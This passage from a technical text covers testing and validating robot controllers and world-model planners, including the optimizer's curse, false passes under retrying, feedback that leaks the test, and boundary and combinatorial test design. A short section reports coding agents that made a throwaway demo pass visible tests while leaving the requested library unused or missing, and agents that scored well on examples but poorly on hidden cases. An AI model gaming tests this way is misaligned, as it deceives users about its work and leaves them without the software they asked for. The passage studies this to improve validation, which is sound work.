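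Σₜ₌₁²⁰⁰ (1 − 0.999ᵗ) ≈ 19

Doubling the length of the task doubles the first figure to 0.4 but nearly quadruples the second, to about 71. This growth is called *compounding error*. Real controllers lie between the two extremes, depending on how well they recover.

A controller often learns little about recovery from demonstrations, because a skilled demonstrator seldom makes the mistakes that the controller will make. Wei and colleagues saw a mild form of this in a controller with two parts, one that chooses a rough direction and one that works out the exact movement. The controller succeeded in 96.0% of ordinary trials when the second part trained only on correct directions, and in 97.2% when that part switched partway through training to the first part's own imperfect choices.

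Cui and colleagues produced a much larger effect by slowing the control loop. At the usual 20 commands per second, the arm completes only about 17% of a requested movement before the next command arrives, so controllers learn to command large movements. At 5 commands per second, the arm completes about 64%, so these large commands make it overshoot. The pooled success rate fell from 0.932 to 0.153. OpenVLA-OFT carries out eight commands before it processes a new image, so the time between images is 0.4 seconds at the usual rate and 1.6 seconds at the slow one. The researchers restored the 0.4-second interval by giving it a new image after every two commands. Its success rose from 10% to 80% of the ordinary level, although the arm still responded to each command in the same unfamiliar way. Most of the damage therefore came from errors that built up between images.

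The form of the commands may also matter. X-VLA, one of the nine models, outputs a destination for the arm, while the others output how far to move from its current position. When a calibration fault rotated every movement, X-VLA's score dropped from 0.976 to 0.968, while OpenVLA-OFT's dropped from 0.966 to 0.673. With a fixed destination, each command can correct any error left by the previous one. X-VLA's training data also differs from that of the other models, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of command form.

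*ZimaBlue* (2026) compares two versions of a controller on a physical robot arm, one of which reacts to new images about three times as fast as the other. Four of the tasks had an ordinary version and a version with glare, flashing lights, clutter or an unfamiliar tablecloth. In the ordinary version, the slow controller succeeded in 36 of 40 trials and the fast one in 35. With the disturbances, the slow controller succeeded in 12 of 40 and the fast one in 23. Faster reactions measurably improved success only with the disturbances, though forty trials per condition is a small sample.

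### Better averages, uneven weak spots

Newer models do much better on LIBERO-Plus, even without training on its disturbances, so fragility on the scale seen in 2025 is not inevitable. In the original study, the best of the ten models scored 69.6% over all 10,030 variants. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured 80.03% for a version of the model ABot-M0 trained only on the ordinary tasks. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) reports 82.5% for its model, which scored 99.0% on ordinary LIBERO, and StellaVLA averaged 85.1%.

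These averages do not show that the weakness has gone, however, because they are not comparable with the 2025 figure of "below 30%". The 80% is an average over seven kinds of disturbance, while the figure below 30% covers only the kinds a model handles worst. The table gives both measures for six models that had not trained on the disturbances, and its averages weight each kind equally.

| Model | Average (%) | Worst kind (%) | Which kind | Source of the scores |
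| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0 | 56.1 | 6.0 | arm's starting pose | Fei and colleagues |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 71.4 | 31.9 | arm's starting pose | Fei and colleagues |
| Libra-VLA | 80.8 | 48.8 | arm's starting pose | Wei and colleagues |
| ABot-M0 | 81.2 | 60.8 | arm's starting pose | Ma and colleagues |
| π0.5 | 85.2 | 73.6 | arm's starting pose | *ZimaBlue* |
| ZimaBlue | 86.7 | 58.1 | camera | *ZimaBlue* |

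The worst scores have improved too, but they don't follow the averages closely. ZimaBlue has the highest average in the table but scored only 58.1% with a moved camera, so π0.5, which scored 78.4%, would be the better choice for a workshop where people often bump the camera. *Leap-VLA* (2026) describes a model with different weaknesses, which scored 77.2% with camera changes but only 53.5% under new lighting and 55.6% with new backgrounds.

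The average success rate in a test is Σ wᵢsᵢ, where sᵢ is the success rate under disturbance i and wᵢ is that disturbance's share of the test. It predicts success in use only if the disturbances occur in the same proportions there. Chen and colleagues note that their own benchmark, in which ten of the 22 disturbances affect the images, would need different weights for a site with frequent communication delays. If a technician remounts the camera and leaves it there, every later run has that one disturbance, and the average hardly matters. The same is true if an opponent chooses the disturbance.

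Even two averages on the same benchmark may not be comparable. *ELMO* (2026) calculates the overall LIBERO-Plus score as the number of successes divided by 10,030, which gives more weight to disturbances with more variants. *ZimaBlue* averages the scores for the seven kinds of disturbance, giving each equal weight. For ABot-M0, the first method gives 80.0% and the second 81.2%. Before testing, *ELMO* also removes stray text from file names, such as camera identifiers, that can appear in the instructions supplied with some variants. Leaving this text in would add a second disturbance to the test.

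A benchmark tests only the conditions its designers thought to include, so a model may do worse in other conditions than in the hardest one tested. For example, π0.5 averages about 85% on LIBERO-Plus but scored 0.75% when given a new task in a familiar scene.

### Whether training on some disturbances helps with others

Fei and colleagues also built a training set of more than 20,000 successful runs with new camera angles, lighting, backgrounds and wording, as well as image noise and extra objects. They left out changes to the arm's starting pose, so the set can be used to test whether training on some kinds of disturbance helps with another. The table shows success on LIBERO-Plus before and after training on this set.

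| Model | Camera moved (in the training set) | Arm starts in a different pose (not in the set) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 55.6% → 92.8% | 21.7% → 30.3% |
| Libra-VLA | 68.9% → 94.5% | 48.8% → 41.8% |
| ZimaBlue | 58.1% → 95.4% | 88.9% → 81.1% |

All three models became very good with moved cameras, but this was an easy form of generalisation because the training and test camera angles differed by only 5 degrees. In tests of the arm's starting pose, one model gained 8.6 points and the other two lost 7 or 8. These losses were not visible in the overall scores, which rose for all three models.

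Cui and colleagues found the same pattern with hardware faults. They compared OpenVLA-OFT with the version that Fei and colleagues had trained on disturbances. The extra training raised the success rate from 0.590 to 0.787 when the main camera moved and from 0.701 to 0.867 when it twisted. The two versions scored within 0.02 of each other on every change that did not affect the main camera, including a twisted wrist camera. Cui and colleagues also retrained OpenVLA-OFT with randomly placed cameras. Two attempts improved some camera scores but did not help with faults that appear only in the arm's motion, and both scored below the original model overall.

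Once a controller has been trained with moved cameras, a moved camera is no longer out of distribution, so a good score with one is little evidence of how the controller handles unfamiliar conditions in general. To measure that, a tester has to hold back whole kinds of disturbance from training, not just individual examples.

The reasoning model trained by Tang and colleagues shows that broader transfer is possible. After training only on simulated LIBERO tasks with one arm, it succeeded in 7 of 30 trials on a real two-armed robot that it had never controlled, and in 18 of 30 after further simulated training on the two kinds of task in those trials. Without any of this training, the same language model succeeded in none. In ordinary conditions, however, the trained model was less reliable than π0.5 and needed about four seconds of reasoning before each move, even on very fast hardware.

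## Plans that succeed only in the simulator

A plan can fail even when nothing like a bumped camera or a slow control loop changes the conditions, because of how a program chose it. A program that tries many plans in a simulator and keeps the one with the best score tends to end up with a plan whose score overstates how well it would work.

Suppose the damaged reactor has a stirrer, and its digital twin wrongly predicts that the top stirring speed adds 10 kW of cooling. The 55% plan uses the ordinary speed, so the error doesn't affect it. But a program that searches for the highest throughput that passes in the twin will try the top speed and settle on about 69%. The twin predicts 70 kW of cooling for 69 kW of heat, but the real reactor has only 60 kW of cooling, so its temperature climbs. This plan is a *false pass*, which means it passes in the sandbox but violates the specification when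 someone carries it out.

### Why the best score is usually too good

Let c(a) be the true cost of plan a, such as how far from the goal it ends. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, write the cost that a model predicts as the true cost plus an error:

ĉ(a) = c(a) + ε(a)

The planner picks the plan with the lowest ĉ, here called â. A plan can get a low ĉ because its true cost is low or because its error is strongly negative, so picking the minimum selects for both. Suppose that the error for each plan, taken alone, averages zero. Then

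E[ĉ(â)] ≤ min c(a) ≤ E[c(â)]

where E is the average over possible errors. The left side holds because the lowest prediction is never above the prediction for the truly best plan, which is right on average. The right side holds because no plan can truly cost less than the best one. On average, then, the chosen plan costs at least as much as the model predicted, and usually more. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, gave the effect its name, and *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates it to overfitting in machine learning.

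The effect grows with the number of plans compared. If all of them are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the top-scoring plan looks better than it is by about 0.85σ with three plans, 2.5σ with 100 and 3.9σ with 10,000. If σ is 2 kW for the reactor's predicted cooling, the top-scoring of 100 such plans would appear to have 5 kW more spare cooling than it really has, which is the entire margin of the 55% plan. The effect is smaller when the plans' true values are further apart, as the figures in Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction show.

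A plan with an inflated score can still be the best choice. If the errors are normally distributed with the same spread for every plan, the plan with the best predicted score is still the best choice, and trying more plans does no harm on average. Trying more plans does harm when the errors are much larger for some plans than for others, because a long search will find the plans with large favourable errors. Learned simulators tend to have uneven errors like these because they predict well near their training data and worse elsewhere. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, tested a simulator that generates video of what a robot's actions would do. The simulator overestimated the success of unfamiliar actions and underestimated that of familiar ones, but it still ranked the robot controllers in the right order.

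### More search, worse plans

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured this effect in three published *world models*, neural networks that learn from recordings to predict where a sequence of actions will lead. The models compress each camera image into a description called a latent state. A plan's predicted score, where lower is better, is mainly the distance between the predicted final latent state and the latent state of a goal image.

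The main planner was the *cross-entropy method* (CEM). It draws 300 random action sequences, uses the world model to score each one, keeps the 30 best and draws 300 new sequences that resemble them. After 30 rounds, it returns the average of the sequences it would draw next. Normally, only this final plan is carried out. Tian and colleagues ran the plan from every round in the task's own simulator, which stood in for reality, so they could see when the search had found a working plan and then replaced it with one that failed.

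In the Wall task, an agent has to go through a door to reach a goal in the next room. With the world model DINO-WM, CEM's success rate over 148 problems peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds and fell to 0.39 after 30. A 60-round search ended at 0.28. The predicted cost kept falling while the true cost rose. CEM had a working plan for 122 of the problems at some point, but its final plan failed on 64 of those. Wherever the researchers could compare the two plans, the failing one had the lower predicted cost.

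The same test covered 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. The highest figure came from MPPI, a related planner, with DINO-WM on Wall. The other six lost 8% or less, and two lost none. Even on Wall, CEM lost only 14% with a different world model, JEPA-WM, so the damage depends heavily on which errors a model has.

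On Wall, the problem came from a mistake in the training data. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the recorded positions show it moving only one. DINO-WM learned both rates, so it underestimated by half how far an action changes the position, though its error on the usual validation data looked normal. The search exploited the mistake by choosing actions that were too large. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, CEM lost only 5% of the problems it had solved, and its final success rate rose to 0.82.

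### Why strange plans did not look strange

Checking for unfamiliar predictions does not reliably catch such plans. Tian and colleagues tried several out-of-distribution scores, including the distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example. They measured how well each score separated failing plans from working ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The nearest-example score got 0.47 on Wall and 0.46 on Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. The best of the other scores got 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube.

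These scores are so poor because CEM searches for plans whose predicted ending resembles the goal, and the goal is an ordinary image. A failing plan's predicted ending therefore looks familiar, even though the plan ends differently when it runs.

Another obvious fix is to limit each action to the range in the training data. On Wall, this *clipping* raised the final success rate from 0.39 to 0.52. On Cube, only 3% of the actions were out of range, and clipping left the share of lost problems at 16%. The failing plans there combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted, which limits on single actions cannot prevent.

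### Reading the actions back

Tian and colleagues propose a *round-trip check* as a repair. They train a small second network on recorded data to infer which action led from one state to the next. During planning, this network infers the actions from the predicted states. If a plan calls for a large movement but its predicted states look like the result of a small one, the plan and its prediction don't match.

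These world models predict one state for every block of five actions, and many different blocks lead to the same state. Moving right twice and then left once, for example, can end in the same place as moving right once. The two states therefore determine only the sum of the actions in a block, so the check compares sums. The planner then minimises

ĉ(a) + λr(a)

where r(a) is the average squared difference between the planned sums and the sums read back, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty makes the planner prefer a working plan to an overrated one if the overrated plan's extra mismatch, multiplied by λ, is larger than its false advantage in predicted cost.

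The table shows success rates for CEM without replanning. TwoRoom is another task with a door.

| Task | Best round | After 30 rounds | With clipping | With round-trip check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wall | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Cube | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| TwoRoom | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The check added at most 3.1% to planning time on Wall and Cube. On Wall, it also beat CEM stopped at its best round, so it does more than undo the damage from later rounds. With CEM alone, about 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates was real at round 10, but only 44% was real at round 20. With the check, 80% was still real at round 20.

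The gains are smaller where the actions don't simply add up. On Reacher, which involves the torques of a jointed arm, success rose only from 0.37 to 0.41. The check brought no significant gain for the six combinations that rarely lost solved problems, and with JEPA-WM on a block-pushing task, success fell from 0.67 to 0.52. Replanning can also make the check less important. Under the standard procedure for Wall, which stops each search after 10 rounds and replans once the agent has acted, CEM reached 0.88 after its second plan, compared with 0.89 with the check.

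The check has a more basic limit because it compares a plan only with the model's own prediction. If the model correctly predicts how the gripper moves but wrongly predicts that it keeps hold of the cube, the actions can match the predicted movement perfectly.

### Failures that more search would fix

A planner can fail because it never tries a good plan or because the world model overrates a bad one. To tell which happened, Jia and colleagues take a problem the planner failed and have the world model score a solution they know works. If that solution scores better than everything the planner tried, the search missed it. Otherwise, the model rated at least one of the plans it tried at least as highly as the working solution.

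With DINO-WM on the block-pushing task PushT, the search had missed a better-scoring solution in 29 of 34 failures. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, it had missed one in none of the 67 failures. When Jia and colleagues made the search four times larger, successes rose from 62 to 70 out of 96 on PushT but slipped from 45 to 43 out of 112 on Metaworld, even though the predicted cost fell on 108 of the Metaworld tasks. A larger search is therefore a reasonable response when the search is missing better-scoring solutions, but useless for failures like those on Metaworld.

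*IMWM* (2026) replaced the learned model with the true dynamics, kept the same search, and found that the planner barely improved, which is further evidence that model error isn't always to blame. But model error can account for more of the failures when the model gets worse. Jia and colleagues stored the PushT model's numbers less precisely and changed nothing else. The share of failures in which the model didn't rate the known solution as better rose from 22% to 80%, and to 100% at the lowest precision.

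### Retrying until a plan passes

A validator that only accepts or rejects plans can also select for its own mistakes. Suppose it passes 95% of good plans and 5% of bad ones. If a share p of the generator's proposals is good, the probability that a passing plan is good is

P(good | pass) = 0.95p / (0.95p + 0.05(1 − p))

If a validator passes 95% of good plans and 5% of bad ones, and half of the proposals are good, then 95% of the plans that pass are good. When only a tenth of the proposals are good, this share falls to 68%, because out of 1,000 proposals, 95 good plans and 45 bad ones pass. The reliability of a pass therefore depends on how often the generator produces good plans in that situation, as well as on the validator.

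Now let the weaker generator try again after each rejection, with every proposal a fresh draw that makes no use of earlier results. Each attempt has a 0.095 chance of ending the loop with a good plan, a 0.045 chance of ending it with a bad one and a 0.86 chance of leading to another attempt. If the loop runs until something passes, the probability of a good plan is

0.095 × (1 + 0.86 + 0.86² + …) = 0.095 / 0.14 ≈ 0.68

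This is the same as for a single attempt. A limit on the number of attempts reduces good and bad passes by the same factor, so it doesn't change the 0.68 either. Retries do raise the chance that some plan passes, from 14% with one attempt to 78% with ten. The chance of ending up with a bad plan also rises, from 4.5% to 25%, because fewer runs end in the safe fallback.

The 0.68 stays constant across attempts only within a single situation. Suppose half of all situations are easy and the rest are hard, and that half of the proposed plans are good in easy situations but only a tenth are in hard ones. A plan that passes on the first attempt is then good with probability 0.89, compared with 0.76 for one that passes on the fifth. By the fifth attempt, most easy situations already have an accepted plan, so the passes come mainly from hard ones.

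Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed this in programming tasks with models that are now old. They accepted a program if it passed a small set of tests, and used a much larger set to check whether it was correct. The share of false passes rose with the number of attempts. With the harm of a wrong program set at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared in detail.

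Sometimes the best limit on attempts is zero. With the same four-to-one ratio, the weaker plan generator above gains an average of 0.68 × 1 and loses an average of 0.32 × 4 for each plan that passes, a net loss of about 0.6. More attempts would only make that loss more frequent.

### When feedback teaches the test

Most planning loops tell the generator why earlier plans were rejected. These reasons can help it find a good plan, but they may also reveal a weakness of the test. Suppose the reactor simulation stops after 30 minutes, and the validator reports that the temperature exceeded its limit at minute 25. A plan that delays the overheating until minute 35 would pass.

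Such feedback can raise or lower the 0.68 probability that a passing plan is good. If it doubles the share of good proposals to 20% and bad plans still pass 5% of the time, the probability rises to 0.83. If bad plans now pass 30% of the time, the probability falls to 0.44, even with the doubled share of good proposals.

In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) looked for this trade-off in programs that had to work and resist attack. They split each task's tests into a visible set and a hidden set, and the hidden tests covered different types of behaviour, not just different numbers. The table covers 465 programs written under each condition.

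| What the model received | Passed the visible tests | Of these, failed a hidden test | Passed both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The task description only | 213 | 12 (5.6%) | 201 |
| The description, then the logs of failed tests | 360 | 49 (13.6%) | 311 |
| The description and all visible tests at the start | 389 | 73 (18.8%) | 316 |

Feedback produced many more good programs, but passing the visible tests became weaker evidence that a program was good. This could have happened even if the models didn't learn to game the tests, because feedback also helps programs for harder tasks pass the visible tests, and those programs are more likely to have other faults.

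In *Building to the Test* (2026), coding agents that could run the tests while they worked made a throwaway demo pass them, and left the software library that the user had requested unused or missing. In Wang, Qian and colleagues' *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents had to build other software agents and could check their work on two example cases. The runs that ended with at least 90 out of 100 on the examples averaged 9.9 on hidden cases. Part of that gap arose because the hidden cases deliberately included stated requirements that the examples left out.

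Letting the generator write its own tests does not solve the problem. *FeatureArc* (2026) follows coding agents through successive changes to a program. Of the stages where the agent's final code passed its own tests, 52.7% also passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) attributes a similar weakness to shared blind spots, since tests written by language models tend to reflect the kinds of errors the models themselves make.

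### Penalties for uncertainty

A planner could avoid plans for which its model is unreliable if it could identify them. A common method is to train several models and add a penalty to the predicted cost when their predictions differ. Tian and colleagues tried this on Wall with five models, and the final success rate rose from 0.39 to 0.61, compared with 0.76 for the round-trip check. The method can fail when models trained on the same faulty data make the same wrong prediction.

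Even when disagreement between predictions shows where the errors are, it may not show how large they are. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) examined a published simulator of the four-legged robot ANYmal D that makes five predictions at each step. At 100 steps ahead, the spread between the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the actual error. But only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated estimate. To reach 68%, the spread would have to be multiplied by 6.6 at one step ahead and by 31 at 100 steps, so no single penalty weight can correct it. In some other simulators that Singh tested, the disagreement was so large that the penalty led controllers to end their simulated runs at once.

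Smith and Winkler's remedy faces the same difficulty. They recommend Bayesian adjustment, which moves each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and moves it further when the estimate is noisier. This works well only if someone knows how noisy the estimates are.

Planners can also stay close to plans that have already worked. For each of 168 new Metaworld tasks, Jia and colleagues averaged the 30 recorded action sequences that best matched the task and carried out the result, without using the world model to choose among them. This solved 127 tasks, while using the model to pick the best of the 30 sequences solved at most 87. The averaging method needs plenty of suitable recordings, and it did badly where the path had to be precise. On Wall, it solved 3 of 64 problems, because the recorded paths go through the door at different times and their average may miss it.

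### A second simulator and held-out conditions

A second simulator helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a tenth of the plans are good, and two simulators each pass 95% of good plans and 5% of bad ones. If their errors are independent, a plan that passes both is good with probability 0.98. If the second always gives the same result as the first, the probability is 0.68, the same as with one simulator.

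Two simulators from different developers can miss the same failures. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated smart-home actions with what a camera recorded. One simulator marked all 240 trials with lights as successful, but in 42 of them the camera showed that the light had not yet reached the right state when the agent checked. A second simulator agreed with the first on every case that both could evaluate.

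In *Two is Better Than One* (2023), however, two driving simulators together predicted the failures of a small physical car's digital twin better than either did alone. The method reports a failure only when both simulators agree, which reduces false alarms. To reduce false passes, a validator should instead reject a plan that fails in either simulator, though this also rejects more good plans. *E2E-Fly* (2026) also uses a second simulator, running drone controllers in it unchanged before they fly to expose any dependence on quirks of the training simulator.

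Testers can also hold back some conditions from the search. For the reactor, the generator might get results for cooling levels of 58, 60 and 62 kW, while the final test uses 57 kW and a feed valve that responds slowly. The generator should receive no result from that final test. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in online experiments, where using one set of data both to choose an option and to estimate its benefit makes the benefit look too large.

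Held-out conditions become less useful the more they are used. If a plan fails the final test and the generator tries again, even "rejected" is feedback, and after enough attempts some plan will pass by luck. A tester needs fresh conditions for later attempts, or a strict limit on how many plans can reach the final test. The record of a pass should include how many plans were tested before it.

Testing a plan under held-out conditions in the same simulator can't reveal an error that affects every condition. The reactor's digital twin would overstate heat removal at the top stirring speed by 10 kW, whatever the cooling level and valve speed. Someone would have to run the real stirrer at top speed and measure the heat removed to find the error.

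## Choosing boundary and novel states

A tester learns more from conditions close to the boundary between success and failure, and from conditions unlike any already tried, than from several similar conditions that the plan passes. For example, the reactor plan works at any cooling level above 55 kW, so tests at 58, 60 and 62 kW would all pass and reveal very little.

### Listing what can vary

A test suite starts with a list of *factors*, the things that can differ between runs. For simulated driving, *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the map, the route, the starting state, the surroundings, the behaviour of other road users and the random seed, plus a text prompt if the simulator takes one. For each factor, the tester needs the *operating range*, the values for which the owner intends to use the system. Engineers of self-driving cars call the full set of these ranges the operational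 design domain. Here is a short list for the damaged reactor, with invented ranges.

| Factor | Expected value | Operating range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooling left after the fault | 60 kW | 57 to 63 kW |
| Throughput after the command | 55% | 52% to 58% |
| Delay before the feed valve moves | none | up to 2 minutes |
| Error of the temperature sensor | none | up to 2 °C either way |
| Temperature of the cooling water | 15 °C | 10 to 20 °C |

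Some factors depend on each other. Warm water removes less heat, so a test that combines the warmest water with the most cooling may use a state that can't occur. The tester can vary such factors together or drop one of them.

Next, the tester should write down the rules for choosing points, such as "test 1% inside and 1% outside every limit", before the first run, so that nobody can pick convenient points afterwards. The record should also show which conditions actually occurred, because a simulator may not produce the ones the tester requested. Cui, Wu and colleagues requested 360 simulated drives, and the simulator produced 56 of them only in part. In one group of 15, the driving system never responded, and someone counting carelessly could have listed those as drives without a crash.

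### Either side of a limit

Some limits are declared, such as the 57 kW of cooling at the bottom of the reactor's operating range. Others depend on the plan. The 55% plan leaves 55 kW of heat against 60 kW of cooling, so it fails if cooling drops below 55 kW, a further loss of 8.3%. Tests at 55.5 and 54.5 kW of cooling would confirm this, since the temperature would fall in the first and climb in the second. Tests at 57.5 and 56.5 kW, on either side of the declared limit, would both pass, so the plan has a small margin at the edge of the reactor's operating range.

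A second fault changes the plan's limit. If the feed valve sticks and throughput settles e percentage points above 55%, the reactor produces 55 + e kW of heat, and the plan can tolerate a further cooling loss of at most (5 − e)/60.

| Throughput reached | Heat | Further loss of cooling at which the plan fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 55 kW | 8.3% |
| 57% | 57 kW | 5.0% |
| 58% | 58 kW | 3.3% |
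| 60% | 60 kW | none |

At 58% throughput, the plan fails below 58 kW of cooling, which is inside the operating range. Either fault alone leaves 2 kW to spare, whether it is 57 kW of cooling at the right throughput or 58% throughput with 60 kW of cooling. With both faults, the reactor is 1 kW short of cooling.

A slow valve matters if the specification has a deadline. With 60 kW of cooling, every minute at full throughput adds 40 kW × 60 s = 2,400 kJ of surplus heat, which the plan's 5 kW margin takes 8 minutes to remove. With 57 kW of cooling, removing the heat from one minute of delay takes 21.5 minutes. If the specification requires the temperature to return to its target within 30 minutes of the throughput cut, a two-minute delay with 57 kW of cooling violates it, even though the temperature eventually returns to target.

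A plan can include limits like these. *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes a planning agent that hands parts of a task to a learned controller. The controller succeeded in 83.7% of trials from new starting poses, which included shifts of up to 4 cm, so the agent should hand over only near the poses the controller trained on. Without an explicit boundary, the agent either gave the controller the whole task or handed over far from its training data, and the success rate was 72.0%.

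### Ladders and bisection

A *severity ladder* raises one disturbance in steps, like the five levels of hardware fault in the robot-arm tests. Once a plan passes at one level and fails at another, *bisection* locates the boundary between them by repeatedly testing the midpoint. Suppose the reactor plan passes at 60 kW and fails at 48 kW. It then fails at 54 kW and passes at 57 and 55.5 kW. After seven midpoint tests, the gap is 12/2⁷, or about 0.09 kW, while evenly spaced tests would need 127 runs to narrow it as far.

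*A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) argues generally for sampling near a boundary instead of uniformly. It covers boundaries where the best action changes, which are also worth testing. For instance, at some level of cooling, shutting off the reactor's feed becomes better than reducing it.

Bisection is less reliable with a learned controller, whose result can vary between runs from the same state. If the controller succeeds 70% of the time at the midpoint, a single run has a 30% chance of putting the midpoint on the failing side. The tester has to repeat each run and decide what success rate counts as a pass.

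*WorldFailBench* (2026) checks learned simulators by comparing success rates at pairs of nearby conditions, where a change in position, orientation or size takes the same controller from success to failure. If the success rate falls from 90% to 30% in the reference environment but only from 90% to 80% in the simulator, the simulator gets the direction right but understates the drop by 50 points. Such near misses are scarce in human demonstrations, which mostly succeed, so *DreamAvoid* (2026) has the robot collect its own cases that narrowly succeed or fail by a single misstep.

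Bisection also assumes that a plan that passes at one level passes at every milder one. That is true of the reactor's cooling but can be false elsewhere. Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, gave four small AI models questions about photographs, then altered the image, the question or both. They used five kinds of change to the image, such as blur, and five to the question, such as typing errors, each at four levels. The table shows how many questions passed the tests on the left but failed under some other combination of changes.

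| Tests passed | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original and all 40 single changes | 28.7% | 25.8% |
| Those, plus 25 combinations with both changes at the top level | 14.1% | 11.4% |
| Those 41, plus 100 combinations with both changes at equal levels | 8.1% | 7.1% |

A model could pass at the top level and still fail at a lower one because each level was sampled separately. Typing errors at level 4 might miss the word misspelled at level 2. Random variation explains little of this, since about 90% of the failures recurred in a second run, while under 1% of matched passes became failures. The averages were also misleading, because fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests failed for either model, but the failures were spread over more than a quarter of the questions.

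### Every pair in fifteen tests

Ten factors that can each take three values have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. At a minute per simulation, testing them all would take 41 days. *Combinatorial testing* covers only the combinations of values within small groups of factors, usually pairs. There are 45 pairs of factors with nine value pairs each, or 405 value pairs in total, and a single test covers 45 of them.

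Fifteen tests are enough to cover every pair of values across the ten factors. The construction starts with only four factors, each with its three values numbered 0, 1 and 2. Two factors, a and b, run through their nine combinations, and the other two take the remainders of a + b and a + 2b after division by 3. These nine tests contain every pair for the four factors. The ten factors then form four groups of two or three, and each group replaces one of the original four, with all its factors sharing the same value. The nine tests now miss only the unequal pairs within a group, such as 0 with 1. Six more tests cover those pairs by taking each group through the six orderings of 0, 1 and 2.

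Such a set of tests is called a *covering array*. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) names several programs that build them, including ACTS and PICT. If some combinations are impossible, the array has to leave them out and still cover every pair that can occur.

The method relies on the assumption, stated in *TestifAI* (2026), that most failures come from interactions among a few factors. The reactor's failure at 57 kW and 58% throughput depends on only two factors, so any array with those two values will include it. The tests could miss a failure that depends on three particular values, because three factors have 27 combinations of values and fifteen tests can include at most fifteen.

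Wan and Wang compared covering arrays with other ways of choosing 25 combined tests per question. The arrays found 53% and 57% of the vulnerable questions for the two Qwen models, while a rule that tried the strongest changes first found 65% and 68%. Failures tended to require a specific combination of four factors, namely the kind and level of image change and the kind and level of text change. Starting with the combinations that had most often caused other models to fail found about 80% for both Qwen models. This method saves queries only if those other models' results are already available, since collecting them would take more than 300,000 queries.

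### States unlike earlier tests

To look for novel states, a tester needs a measure of distance. *Dispersion*, one of the measures that Corso and colleagues describe, is the distance from the most isolated untested point to its nearest test:

max over x of min over i of d(x, xᵢ)

where x is any condition in the space, xᵢ is a tested one and d is the distance between them. If the reactor tests are at 50, 52 and 60 kW, the most isolated point between 50 and 60 is 56 kW, which is 4 kW from the nearest test, so that is where the next test should go. *Star discrepancy* measures clustering instead. Two of the three tests lie between 50 and 52 kW, which is a fifth of the range, so that stretch has 2/3 − 1/5 = 0.47 more than its share. The star discrepancy is the largest such excess over all regions.

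*Novelty search* applies the idea to a run's behaviour rather than its starting conditions. It describes each run by a few numbers, such as the reactor's peak temperature and the minutes until recovery, and scores the run by its average distance from the most similar runs in an archive. It then tries variations on the highest-scoring runs. A related method, MAP-Elites, divides the possible behaviours into a grid and keeps one run in each cell, for example the one with the smallest safety margin. This gives the tester a collection of different close calls, whereas a search aimed only at violations may keep returning the same failure.

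As with out-of-distribution states, whether a state counts as novel depends on which features are used to describe it. If the description includes only peak temperature and recovery time, a stuck valve and a faulty sensor may look like the same event. If it also includes the temperature of the control room, the search can use all its test runs on states that differ only in that temperature. The distance between two states is also a poor guide to whether the plan becomes unsafe. The reactor plan passes at 56 kW and fails at 54 kW, but passes at both 70 kW and 120 kW.

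It may not be obvious which description to use for images. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that two pictures can look the same to a person and produce very different activity inside a neural network. A set of a hundred photographs and thousands of noisy copies is repetitive when judged by appearance but may be diverse when judged by network activity.

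Full coverage of a state space may also be impossible because some states are unreachable by any sequence of disturbances. For such cases, Corso and colleagues describe tracking how much each new test adds to coverage and stopping when the gains become small.

### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, gives a reason to test both boundary and novel states. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when a camera system works as designed but doesn't recognise a pedestrian under a large umbrella. The standard sorts scenarios into four areas.

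| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2: improve the design or restrict its use |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3: search for these scenarios |

Testing moves a scenario from unknown (bottom row) to known (top row), and a better design moves it from hazardous (right column) to not hazardous (left column). The aim is to shrink both hazardous areas until the remaining risk is acceptable. Boundary tests mostly map the edge of the known hazardous area (area 2), while tests of novel states can reveal scenarios in the unknown hazardous area (area 3).

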